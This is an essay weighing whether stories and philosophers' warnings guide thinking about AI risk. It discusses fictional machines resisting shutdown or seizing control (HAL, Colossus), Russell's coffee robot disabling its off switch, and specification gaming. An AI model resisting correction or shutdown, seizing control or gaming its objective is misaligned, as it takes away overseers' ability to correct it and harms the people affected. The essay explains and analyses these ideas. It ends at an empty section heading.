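# Are Stories and Philosophers' Warnings about Intellect without Morality a Useful Guide to the Risks of Advanced AI?

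## The stories, the philosophers' warnings and what a guide would have to do

Fiction and philosophy have long warned about minds that reason and plan well but care nothing for what is right or what people want. A short name for this is *unguided intellect*. Stories about artificial servants are older still. In the *Iliad*, golden mechanical women attend the smith god Hephaistos. In other Greek tales a bronze warrior, Talos, guards the shores of Crete, and in a Jewish legend the Golem of Prague runs amok. Most of these early servants have no will of their own, and the trouble starts when their owners lose control of them. Over the past two centuries writers have given artificial beings minds, and since the 1960s those minds have often been computers.

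People now use these stories in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), and they disagree about whether they should. They disagree partly because some people misremember the plots, and partly because they mean different things by "guide".

### Three kinds of story

The plots differ most in what causes the harm. In stories of the *literal-minded servant*, a power does exactly what someone asked, and the harm follows from the request. In stories of the *rebellious creation*, a created being turns on its makers, often after neglect or servitude. In stories of the *cold reasoner*, a mind harms people because it does not take them into account or because they are in its way.

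The best-known story of a literal-minded servant is Goethe's 1797 ballad *Der Zauberlehrling* ("The Sorcerer's Apprentice"). An apprentice waits until the old sorcerer has gone out, then orders a broom to stand on two legs and fetch water for a bath. The broom runs to the river and back until every basin is full, and the apprentice realizes he has forgotten the word that would turn it back. He calls it spiteful and a creature from hell, and splits it with a hatchet, but both halves get up and go for more water. The master comes home and ends the flood with a few words. The broom carries out a clear enough order, but the apprentice has no way to stop it, and in his panic he only guesses that it is spiteful.

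W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw* (1902) is a much crueller story of the same kind. A soldier brings the White family a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. Mr White wishes for two hundred pounds to pay off the house. The next day, a man from his son Herbert's firm tells the parents that the machinery there has killed Herbert. The firm admits no liability but offers them two hundred pounds in compensation. The mother later makes her husband wish their son alive again, and something knocks at the door in the night. Before she can draw the bolt, he uses the last wish, which the reader is never told, and she opens the door to an empty road.

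AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, groups the apprentice with King Midas and the genies as stories in which a character gets what he literally asks for and fails to foresee the rest. That description fits Midas, whose touch turns even his food to gold, but it fits the monkey's paw less well. In Jacobs's story, the soldier says a holy man put a spell on the paw to show that fate rules people's lives and that those who interfere with it come to grief. The spell was meant to cause harm, so a more carefully worded wish might not have saved Herbert. Gordon R. Dickson's story "Computers Don't Argue" (1965) is a purer modern case, because nobody in it wishes the victim any harm. A book-club member sends back an unwanted copy of *Kidnapped*, and the club bills him for it again. Someone miscodes his record, and the debt becomes a kidnapping charge and then, because the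 records list Robert Louis Stevenson as dead, a murder charge. His pardon goes astray because of another wrong code.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the model for the rebellious creation, though the creature takes a long time to rebel. Victor Frankenstein works for nearly two years to bring a body to life, then runs from it in disgust. The creature hides beside a poor family's cottage and learns to speak and read by observing them. When he sees that his thefts of food leave them hungry, he lives on berries and nuts instead, and he cuts their firewood at night. He reads *Paradise Lost* and Plutarch's *Lives*, and says he felt an ardour for virtue. When he shows himself to the family, the blind father speaks kindly to him, but the son beats him. The creature could kill the son but holds back. He burns down the cottage after the family has fled. Later he saves a girl from drowning,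 and a man shoots him. His first killing, of Victor's young brother, comes after all this. He tells Victor, "I am malicious because I am miserable", and asks for a companion as lonely and ugly as himself.

A century later, the Czech writer Karel Capek (1923) set his play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, first staged in Prague in 1921, in a factory that makes artificial workers by the million from something like living flesh. Domin, the general manager, explains that the engineer who designed them left out whatever did not help the work, so that they "have an enormously developed intelligence, but they have no soul". Manufacturers buy them as labourers and governments buy them as soldiers. Ten years later, a newspaper reports that Robot troops have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians in an occupied territory, "evidently at the order of their commander". Soon the Robots organise,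 declare man their enemy and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

People tend to forget what caused the revolt. Dr Gall, the factory's chief physiologist, confesses that three years earlier he secretly began altering the Robots. He changed a few hundred of them, mainly adjusting what he calls their irritability. Domin's wife, Helena, had asked Gall to give them souls. She thought that if they were a little more human, they would understand people and could not hate them. One of the altered Robots, Radius, sweats with fear when Gall threatens him with death, and announces that he wants to be master over people. By the end he has learned his reasons from human books: "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings." Other characters explain the revolt differently. Busman, who keeps the accounts, points out that there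 is only one altered Robot for every million of the old kind, and blames the number of Robots. Alquist blames profit. When G. B. Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others discussed *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* in public in London, Capek complained that critics paid too much attention to the Robots and that he had been more interested in the men.

The cold reasoner appears mostly in stories from the computer age. In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports a fault in a part that turns out to be working, and the two astronauts who are awake privately agree to disconnect it. HAL finds out and kills one of them outside the ship, shuts off the life support of three more in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man back in, saying he would endanger the mission. He gets in anyway and takes HAL's memory apart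 piece by piece.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film based on a novel by D. F. Jones, the initial plan sounds more reasonable. The United States hands its nuclear missiles to a sealed computer, Colossus, so that no frightened or angry person can start a war. Colossus discovers a similar Soviet machine and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments give way. Colossus, which was built to prevent war, then announces that it will rule, that there will be no more war, and that it will kill those who resist.

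### Which of them are about intellect without morality

World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) treats Frankenstein's creature, the Robots, HAL and many other film machines as one cautionary tale, in which people's hubris leads them to make the beings that undo them. The plots are broadly similar, but they suggest conflicting remedies, which matters to anyone who wants advice from them. If the trouble with Colossus is that it has no feeling for people, the obvious remedy is to give such a machine some feeling. Helena tries roughly that in *R.U.R.*, and by Gall's account it starts the revolt.

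Colossus is the clearest case of unguided intellect among these characters. It plans better than its makers and treats their wishes only as obstacles. The humanoid robots of Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) come close. Their instructions are to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they are prepared to use permanent tranquillisers or lobotomy for the sake of general happiness. Williamson's story falls between two types, since the robots take their instructions literally and are also clever enough to enforce them. Capek's unaltered Robots also fit the description, since they have great intelligence and no soul. But a commander orders the massacre that newspapers report before the revolt, so the missing morality there is at least partly the commander's.

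It is unclear whether HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a cold reasoner or a rebellious creation. In Michael Shallis's 1984 reading, HAL decided that the astronauts were not committed to the mission's success and took their alarm as proof, which makes it a cold reasoner, if a rather paranoid one. The philosopher Edward Ballard wrote in 1978 that HAL had become hostile to its operator, which is closer to a rebellious creation. The film supports both readings, and HAL tells the man who is dismantling it that it is afraid. People disagree about Skynet, the military computer of the *Terminator* films, in the same way. AISafety.info reports that many in the field dislike comparing AI risk to Skynet because Skynet is popularly seen as malicious, while the risk they have in mind is amoral. Others answer that Skynet attacks because it understands that humans threaten its goals, without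 needing to hate them.

*Frankenstein* does not fit the fear of intellect without morality at all. The creature has a conscience before he has a grievance, and Shelley shows him losing it over several chapters. The revolt in *R.U.R.* does not fit either, at least on Gall's explanation, because its leaders are the Robots who feel fear and pride. Both works could as easily support the opposite worry, that a made being with feelings is dangerous when people treat it badly. The broom and the paw are poor examples for a different reason, since neither shows much sign of intellect. So the two most famous works in the tradition are poor examples of the fear that people most often cite them for, and the better examples come from less famous works.

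Philosophers expressed that fear about people long before anyone could have it about machines. Plato, Aristotle and Kant each observed that cleverness or self-command makes a bad person more dangerous, and Hume held that reason finds the means to our ends but doesn't supply them. None of them was thinking of an artificial mind, and whether their remarks apply to one is a separate question.

### Some terms from AI research

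Much of the present argument concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer makes one in two stages. In *pretraining*, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of text. That text includes a great deal of fiction. In *post-training*, the developer trains the model further, for instance on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own answers, which shapes how it behaves as an assistant.

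An *AI agent* is an AI system that can use tools to take actions over many steps, as well as answer in text. It may search the web, write and run programs, change files or send messages to reach a goal someone has set. This difference matters when people compare AI with the stories, because the broom flooded the house by fetching water, which a system that only answers in text could not do.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. The definition would cover Colossus, as well as a far more ordinary program that found an unwanted shortcut through its task. It would not cover the massacre in *R.U.R.* if the newspaper is right about the commander, because harm that a system does at the wish of the person in charge is usually called misuse.

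People sometimes confuse two further claims that come up constantly. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. This is only a claim about which combinations are possible, so someone who accepts it could still think that developers will nearly always end up with well-behaved systems. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. For example, an agent that wanted only to finish a space mission and an agent that wanted only to prevent war might both resist being switched off, and neither would need to value its own survival for its own sake. HAL and Colossus illustrate this claim but aren't evidence for it, because Kubrick and Jones could make their machines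 do whatever the plot needed.

### What "a useful guide" can mean

A story can be useful in at least three ways, and a story that is useful in one way may be useless in another.

A story can be a *source of hypotheses*. A reader of Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" might check whether a real system stops when its user tells it to, and whether a clumsy attempt to stop it makes matters worse. A story that is false in every detail can still suggest a good experiment, because an idea's origin doesn't affect whether it passes a test. This is a low standard, and most of the stories above would meet it. But someone who takes all their hypotheses from fiction will test only for the failures that novelists happened to think of, and will think they have been more thorough than they have.

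A much stronger claim is that the stories are evidence of how likely the danger is. Let *p* be the probability that writers would have produced stories like these if thinking machines were going to be dangerous, and *q* the probability that they would have produced them if the machines were going to be harmless. By Bayes's rule, the existence of the stories should multiply a reader's odds on danger by *p/q*. If writers would have told the same stories either way, *p/q* is one, and odds that start at one to nine stay there however many stories there are. World Literature Today gives a reason to think that the ratio is near one: stories depend on conflict, and a machine that quietly does its job provides very little.

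Critics call treating invented events as observations *generalisation from fictional evidence*. AISafety.info warns its readers against this and asks them to take the comparisons as "illustrations rather than arguments". An illustration helps people understand a claim, but support for the claim has to come from elsewhere.

A story can still give some evidence about the things its author knew, which partly answers this objection. Capek had never seen a Robot, but he had seen factories, armies and shareholders, and what he wrote about them may well rest on observation. In the works described here, that evidence is mostly about people.

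The stories can also be a *reason for caution*. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and someone can likewise think a disaster unlikely but want to guard against it because it would be so bad or could not be undone. A vivid story may get them to take the possibility seriously when a bare probability would not. The story does not have to be evidence for this purpose, but fear alone is not enough. Precautions take money and effort, so deciding how much to spend on them requires an estimate of the risk, which the story cannot provide. The precaution also has to suit the danger. Helena in *R.U.R.* is the most cautious person on the island after Alquist, and she acts on her fears twice. She has the Robots made more human so that they will not hate people, and she burns the secret of their manufacture so that the factory will have to close. By Gall's account the change brought on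 the revolt, and the papers she burned were the only thing the besieged humans could still have bargained with.

These differences explain why people who argue about the stories are often addressing different questions. An engineer who calls *The Terminator* useless usually means, correctly, that it gives no information about probabilities. A novelist who replies that the warnings deserve attention is talking about caution, and may also be correct. The two could agree on every fact about the film and AI and still keep arguing, unless one of them asked what the other wanted to use the story for.

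## The case that old stories describe a real problem

One argument for the usefulness of the old stories is that tales of the literal-minded servant share a structure with a real engineering problem. A person gives a powerful agent a purpose, leaves out something important, and notices too late to stop what follows. Someone can accept this argument without believing that anything like the stories' plots will happen. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made the argument in 1960, and later writers have added to it more than they have changed it.

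### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* by disagreeing with a common reason for dismissing the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. People believed that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put into it, and concluded that the makers could always step in and change what it did.

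Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. Wiener's later book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) describes how such programs work. The program scores each legal move on several weighted factors, such as the pieces it would gain or lose and how freely it could move afterwards, and plays the move with the highest score. From time to time it stops playing, reviews its past games, and changes the weights to those that would have correlated best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of this, a checkers program could beat its programmer, though it was still clumsy in the endgame. The programmer had chosen only the factors, and the program had worked out the weights from its own games.

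Wiener's conclusion was mostly about time. He allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but the machine may have finished its task by then. A driver who needs a second to react can hit a wall in that second, however well he understands cars. So a machine can get out of its owner's control by being faster than he is, even if it isn't cleverer. Wiener compared the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch doesn't help an owner who has no way of knowing when to press it.

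Wiener then applied this to war. He thought it quite likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. No army could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. The machine would have to learn from a war game, and someone would have to write the rules for winning it. If those rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine could well find a policy that won "a nominal victory on points" but sacrificed everything the country cared about, including its survival.

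In the book, Wiener adds that the people who write the rules may have reasons to get them wrong. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so all estimates of the damage were guesses. Low estimates suited generals who wanted a purpose and companies that sold missiles, and Wiener thought many of them would "forget to mention that the son should survive".

That phrase refers to *The Monkey's Paw*, which Wiener discusses along with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" as a story about magic that carries out requests literally. He chooses his stories rather loosely. The paw is a doubtful case, given the holy man's motive. Wiener also lists the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who frees a genie from a jar, but that genie has sworn to kill whoever lets him out, which has nothing to do with taking words literally. But Wiener's argument does not depend on these examples, because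 he gives a general reason for expecting trouble.

The reason is that disaster is likely wherever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" work towards a common purpose and the communication between them about that purpose is incomplete. Communication between people is incomplete too, but they usually manage because they share most of the conditions they leave unsaid. If Mr White had asked a neighbour for two hundred pounds, the neighbour would have taken for granted that his son should stay alive. An agency that is foreign in Wiener's sense shares none of these conditions, so it gives no weight to any that its user fails to mention.

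An incomplete instruction is fairly harmless if the person who gave it can watch the results and change it. Wiener points out that people mostly get what they want by comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if it looks wrong. The danger grows when the machine makes all the corrections itself and nobody can inspect it until it has finished. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatic car unless it had a handle for taking over when he saw a tree coming. He wrote in 1960 that when people cannot interfere in time, they had better be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

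### The bottle factory

Wiener's plainest example is an ordinary business. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and he goes bankrupt with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Suppose a factory's customers will buy 100 bottles a month at $2 each, and each bottle costs $1 to make. If the factory makes 100 bottles, it earns a profit of $100 a month. Now the owner tells a new machine to maximise output, and it makes 300 bottles a month. Output, the machine's measure of success, has tripled. But the factory still sells only 100 bottles for $200 and now spends $300, so it loses $100 a month. After six months the owner has lost $600 and has 1,200 unsold bottles.

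| Bottles made each month | Machine's score (output) | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | $80 |
| 100 | 100 | $100 |
| 110 | 110 | $90 |
| 200 | 200 | $0 |
| 300 | 300 | −$100 |

The machine is not broken. The owner cared about profit and asked for output, and up to 100 bottles the two rise together. If he had spent years with an old machine that could make only 80, he would have seen profit rise and fall with output every month, and could reasonably have decided that output was a good thing to ask for. His mistake starts to cost him money only when he buys a better machine. Wiener makes the same point about technology in general, arguing that a partial view of human purposes did little harm in the past because people lacked the means to act on it fully.

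AI researchers call this kind of result *specification gaming*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The method is often one the designer never thought of. For example, Quanta Magazine describes a machine that satisfied its objectives by always driving backward.

### Russell and King Midas

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used Wiener's warning to criticise his own field's methods. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, calls it the King Midas problem and credits Wiener with identifying it. He objects to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and build a machine to achieve it as well as possible. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, notes that much of engineering and economics also works this way, by minimising a cost or maximising a benefit. This is fine for Go,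 where winning is all the programmer wants from the program. But Russell thinks there is very little chance of writing down everything that matters in the wider world.

Russell's most precise claim, in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), is that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but the objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is less than *n*, it will often set the other variables to extreme values. The objective includes no penalty for changing those variables, so if changing one further raises the score even slightly, nothing in the objective stops the system from changing it as far as it can go. In the bottle factory, the variable left out is unsold stock, which rises until the machine reaches its capacity.

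The article *Edge instantiation* distinguishes this tendency from ordinary vagueness. If someone asks a machine for smiles, many things could count as a smile, and one chosen at random might look normal. But the solution with the *most* smiles will make each one as small as possible. The strange result comes from searching for the highest score, so a clearer definition of a smile would not necessarily prevent it.

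The word "often" in Russell's claim is an important qualification. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that the claim isn't obviously true in general. It probably holds when a system is maximizing or minimizing some quantity, but it may fail when the system only has to bring a quantity to some plausible value. If the owner had asked for 100 bottles a month, the warehouse would probably have stayed empty. However, the post's title suggests that steadier goals can be dangerous too, and the owner could have asked for 100 only if he already knew the demand.

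Adding missing conditions to a machine's instructions can work when each mistake is local and engineers can find many of them in simulators or on test drives. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as fast as possible. A car that took this literally would drive at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through the traffic. The passenger can keep adding conditions until the car drives roughly like a skilled person in a bit of a hurry. Russell doubts that this would work for a superintelligent system with effects on the whole world, since nobody could simulate the world or try again. He imagines one that looks for a cure for cancer and gives everybody tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. In another of his examples, a machine reverses ocean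 acidification with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

In Wiener's account, the owner is too slow to stop his machine. Russell adds that the machine has a reason to prevent him from stopping it. A simple example of instrumental convergence is a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so if it is intelligent enough to see this, it has a reason to disable the switch.

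Russell's remedy, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that a machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what those are, and that it should learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the bottle machine thinks making 300 bottles is equally likely to gain the owner $100 or lose him $100. The owner's expected gain is zero whether the machine goes ahead or shuts itself down. If it leaves the decision to the owner, who knows which case is true, he will let it run in the good case and stop it in the bad one, for an expected gain of $50. So a machine that is unsure what its owner wants does better, even by its own standard, when it leaves him in charge of the switch,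 while a machine that was already certain would gain nothing by deferring to him.

That calculation assumes the owner judges correctly, and Russell counts human irrationality among the unsolved problems. A machine that assumed people always act rationally might watch someone lose at chess and conclude that he wanted to lose.

Russell gives good reasons to think that people will leave important things out of fixed objectives, and that a very capable machine pursuing those objectives would harm them as a result. His argument does not establish his stronger claim that, if AI stays with the standard model, it is "almost inevitable" that machines will take control in pursuit of the wrong objectives. Whether anyone will build such a machine, let it act on a fixed objective and fail to notice the trouble in time depends on how engineers behave. The best-known objection to the whole argument is partly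 about their behavior.

### Brilliant and imbecilic at once

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that these scenarios refute themselves. Pinker (2019), in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, says that they depend on two absurd premises. People would have to be gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. And the AI would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter and people's brains, yet "so imbecilic" that it caused disasters by misunderstanding simple requests. Balancing conflicting goals is not an extra that engineers might forget to add to an intelligent system, he says, because it is part of what intelligence is, and so is working out what a speaker means in context. (Pinker also accuses believers in rebellious machines of projecting human psychology onto them, but that is a separate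 complaint.)

His point about misunderstanding is a good one, and it holds against some popular versions of the Midas argument. *Artificial Intelligence King Midas Problem*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on technological risk, imagines a household robot that finds no meat in the house and cooks the family's cat because it does not understand that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. A robot clever enough to run a household would surely know that. Real systems have also become much better at this kind of understanding. In 2020 Pinker complained that digital assistants listed the nearest McDonald's when someone asked for nearby fast food that was not McDonald's, a mistake chatbots now rarely make.

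But a system may understand what people meant and still not act on it, because its designers built it to pursue something else. Russell made part of this reply in a debate with Pinker on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). He said Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean that a system always behaves as people would wish. There is no problem under that definition, but it doesn't include a way to build such a system.

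Shortly before the passage about imbecility, Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. He uses this to argue that a clever machine would not automatically want to dominate people, but by the same reasoning it would not automatically want to help them either. (The orthogonality thesis addresses whether intelligence and goals really are this independent.) Knowing what its owner meant would change what the machine does only if that knowledge bears on the machine's goal.

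Suppose the bottle machine can forecast demand perfectly and fully understands that its owner wants to make money. If its objective is still output, it will correctly predict his bankruptcy and make 300 bottles anyway, because profit is not part of its score. A worker paid by the bottle might do the same, even if he could see the full warehouse and understood the problem.

Pinker could answer that no competent engineer would build a machine that understood its owner and ignored him. In the debate he points out that even carmakers design for more than one goal, adding brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter to a machine meant to get people from one place to another. He quotes Russell's remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because that is what building bridges means. Both men want machines that use their understanding of people. Pinker expects ordinary engineering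 to produce them, while Russell thinks the field has to give up its standard model first.

The car gives some support to both Russell and Pinker. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters widely only in the 1970s, after decades of exhaust fumes. Russell would predict that they would leave something important out of the design, and Pinker would predict that they would correct it and civilisation would survive. Pinker reports that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This is Wiener's idea of feedback working well, but it depends on accidents that people can survive and count. Wiener made much the same point about the "failsafe" devices of his day, which make a machine fail harmlessly. He said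 they are useful against a danger that engineers already understand but of very little value against one that nobody has recognised.

So Pinker's point about testing is strong when systems improve gradually and their owners measure the right thing. In the bottle factory, an owner who moved from 100 bottles to 110 would see his profit fall from $100 to $90 and could change the instruction before losing much. An owner who went straight from 80 to 300, or who looked only at output, would get no such warning. Neither the objection nor the reply settles which of these owners AI developers will resemble. That depends on how fast their systems improve and what they measure, and fables contain no information about either.

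### What the position does not claim

None of this requires a machine to hate anyone. The bottle machine has no attitude to its owner. Russell says that a machine could cause a catastrophe without becoming conscious and generating its own objectives, because people would have given it the dangerous ones. He does not expect anyone to ask a machine to take over the world, and in *Human Compatible* he thinks the objective is more likely to be profit, the time users spend on a service, or higher scores on happiness surveys. A machine with the last objective could succeed by lowering what people expect from life, which would be easier than improving their circumstances.

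The position also does not predict that any particular story will come true. A well-known thought experiment describes an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Russell told Pinker that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made it famous, does not consider it one of the likelier ways for humanity to end. Russell also said that he was not claiming AI would destroy people whatever they did. His own stories about tumours and oxygen are invented too. Even if a chemist showed that no catalyst could do what the ocean story describes, the owner of the bottle factory would still have asked for the wrong thing.

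## The case that stories mislead because they must entertain

Wiener and Russell used stories to introduce arguments that don't depend on them. Most people know the stories but not the arguments, and critics think this gives them a distorted idea of what could go wrong. Novelists and film studios choose plots that will hold an audience, so the futures people see most often may be quite different from what is likely to happen.

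### Why nobody films the sudden ending

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem *good-story bias* in 2002, in an article on threats to human survival. Nobody has seen humankind go extinct, so people's sense of how it might happen may come largely from films, television and novels. These make some scenarios familiar, and familiar scenarios seem more probable. Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly dies out, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it. He wrote that this scenario "wouldn't be much fun to watch", though he thought it might be much more probable than a war in which human heroes drive off an army of robots.

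Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sudden extinction is five times as likely as a robot war, but studios make fifty films about the war for every one about the extinction. Someone who judged likelihood by how easily each came to mind would think the war fifty times as likely as the extinction, and would be wrong by a factor of 250. This would be true even if every film about the war accurately showed how it would go, because the error comes from how few films are about the extinction.

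Bostrom recommended putting less confidence in the dramatic scenarios and more in the boring ones. He added that this might raise the overall estimate of the probability of extinction, because people had been overlooking the boring scenarios. Someone who dismisses AI risk as "just *The Terminator*" makes only half of this correction, because they discount the robot war without giving more weight to less dramatic possibilities.

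### What a story has to leave out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, has spent much of his career warning that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, but frightening films about it annoy him. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) complains that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

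Yudkowsky agrees with Bostrom about the bias, but thinks that a reader who corrected for it perfectly still wouldn't have a forecast. A forecast of something uncertain spreads probability over several outcomes, but an author has to pick one to keep the story readable, even if the characters don't know what will happen. He shows this with a parody in which the hero creeps into an alien ship carrying a weapon that has a 30 percent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 percent chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45 percent chance of being a black discus from Stonehenge.

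The author also has to decide many other things, and each decision makes the whole story less probable. Suppose a plot has ten details, and each is 80 percent likely given that the ones before it have come true. The chance of the first two together is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and the chance of all ten is about 11 percent. Eighty percent is generous for a thriller. If each detail were 50 percent likely, the chance of all ten would be about one in a thousand.

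Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more likely, because every future in which A and B both happen is also one in which A happens. But the detail often makes the scenario feel more likely, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave a higher probability, apparently because the invasion gave them a story about how the break could happen.

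The 11 percent is the chance of one exact plot, and the remaining 89 percent covers all other outcomes, some of them also bad. If Colossus had found no Soviet machine to link with, the film's plot would not have come true, but a computer in charge of nuclear missiles might have threatened people anyway. A cheerful story with ten details is no more likely than a gloomy one. So the arithmetic is a good reason to distrust any particular plot, but it is no measure of how likely the broader danger is.

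Yudkowsky next argues that a possibility needs evidence before it deserves attention. He calls the future of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. A 100-bit proposition has so many rivals that its odds start at about one in 2 to the power of 100, a 31-digit number. After 98 bits of evidence the odds would be one to four, and the capsules would be worth discussing. Five more bits would bring the odds to eight to one in favour. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth discussing, and people who begin by asking whether AI will put us in capsules have skipped gathering it.

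The figure of 100 is only an illustration, since nobody has counted the possible futures. It also applies to the capsules, not to AI risk in general. The claim that some AI system will do serious harm its makers did not intend is much less specific, so it needs much less evidence to be worth considering.

### Films as precedents

A film can also set the terms of a debate between people who all know that it is fiction. Yudkowsky says that journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy who longs for his mother's love, though they never told him it would be like *2001*. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, which rules out most of the options before anyone answers.

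*The Matrix* has a similar effect, in his view, because it makes people picture two sides and a long war. They ask who will win and who ought to win, instead of how many different kinds of mind an AI could have or how much the outcome depends on how people set things up at the start. Arguing against the film doesn't help much, because the conversation is still about robot armies.

Yudkowsky also thinks people remember films as if they were history. When he asks people to imagine a very smart AI, some reply, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", as if they were asking about the fall of an Italian city-state. Audiences clearly did not take the films as a prediction, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date the films give for the war.

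Yudkowsky admits to doing this himself. In one discussion, somebody argued that linking brains to computers wouldn't make people much more intelligent, citing a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were real. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps because of what Vinge expected to happen and perhaps for the sake of the plot.

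He thinks the worst effect is that readers use other people's imaginations instead of their own. When someone mentions brain implants, people think of the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, and wonder whether the future will contain them. They do not ask how anyone could know that implants make people less kind.

Yudkowsky's points about probability hold regardless of how films affect audiences. His claims about how films affect people's judgement are less secure, because he supports them mainly with his own conversations and with research on priming, in which briefly seeing a word influences later judgements. Several famous priming results have since failed to replicate. Experiments on film audiences test his claims more directly.

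### The machine that wants to rule

Pinker expects no catastrophe, but his complaint about the stories starts with a similar point. The introduction to his essay quotes him as saying that disaster scenarios are "cheap to play out in the probability-free zone of our imaginations". Its examples include Pandora, Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, Frankenstein, HAL and the millennium bug.

Pinker also explains why the machines in these stories so often want power. AI dystopias, he says, "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Human intelligence came from natural selection, which is competitive, so in people the ability to reason comes with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources. People then assume that these goals are part of intelligence, and that a more intelligent machine would domesticate or wipe out humans, as humans did to less intelligent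 animals. Pinker replies that this confuses "a circuit in the limbic brain of a certain species of primate" with intelligence itself. A machine designed by engineers did not evolve by natural selection, and he sees no reason why it should become a megalomaniac.

This is a fair criticism of many of the stories. Radius in *R.U.R.* wants to be master over people, and Colossus addresses the world like a dictator. The criticism doesn't apply to the enchanted broom, which wants nothing, and it applies less to Russell's coffee robot, which would disable its off switch only so that it could fetch the coffee. Pinker gives good reasons to doubt that a clever machine would want power for its own sake, but he doesn't show that it would have no use for power as a means to something else.

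Human motives may also get into a machine without evolution. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about rivalry and ambition. Pinker pointed out in 2019 that no program had made a move towards taking over the lab. Whether that is still a fair description depends on later incidents.

Yudkowsky and Pinker both reject films as evidence, but they disagree about which way the films are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a long war against robots is too hopeful a scenario, because a machine far more intelligent than people would not need to fight one. Pinker thinks the scenario is too gloomy, because he sees no reason for the machine to attack and expects engineers to test what they build. So people who reject *The Terminator* as evidence about AI can still hold almost any opinion about the danger.

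For the same reason, showing that a risk has appeared in a film doesn't refute it. If writers would have told a story whether or not the danger was real, the story isn't evidence for or against the danger. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Anyone who dismissed such weapons in 1939 because they had appeared in that novel would have been proved wrong by 1945.

### Insight without evidence

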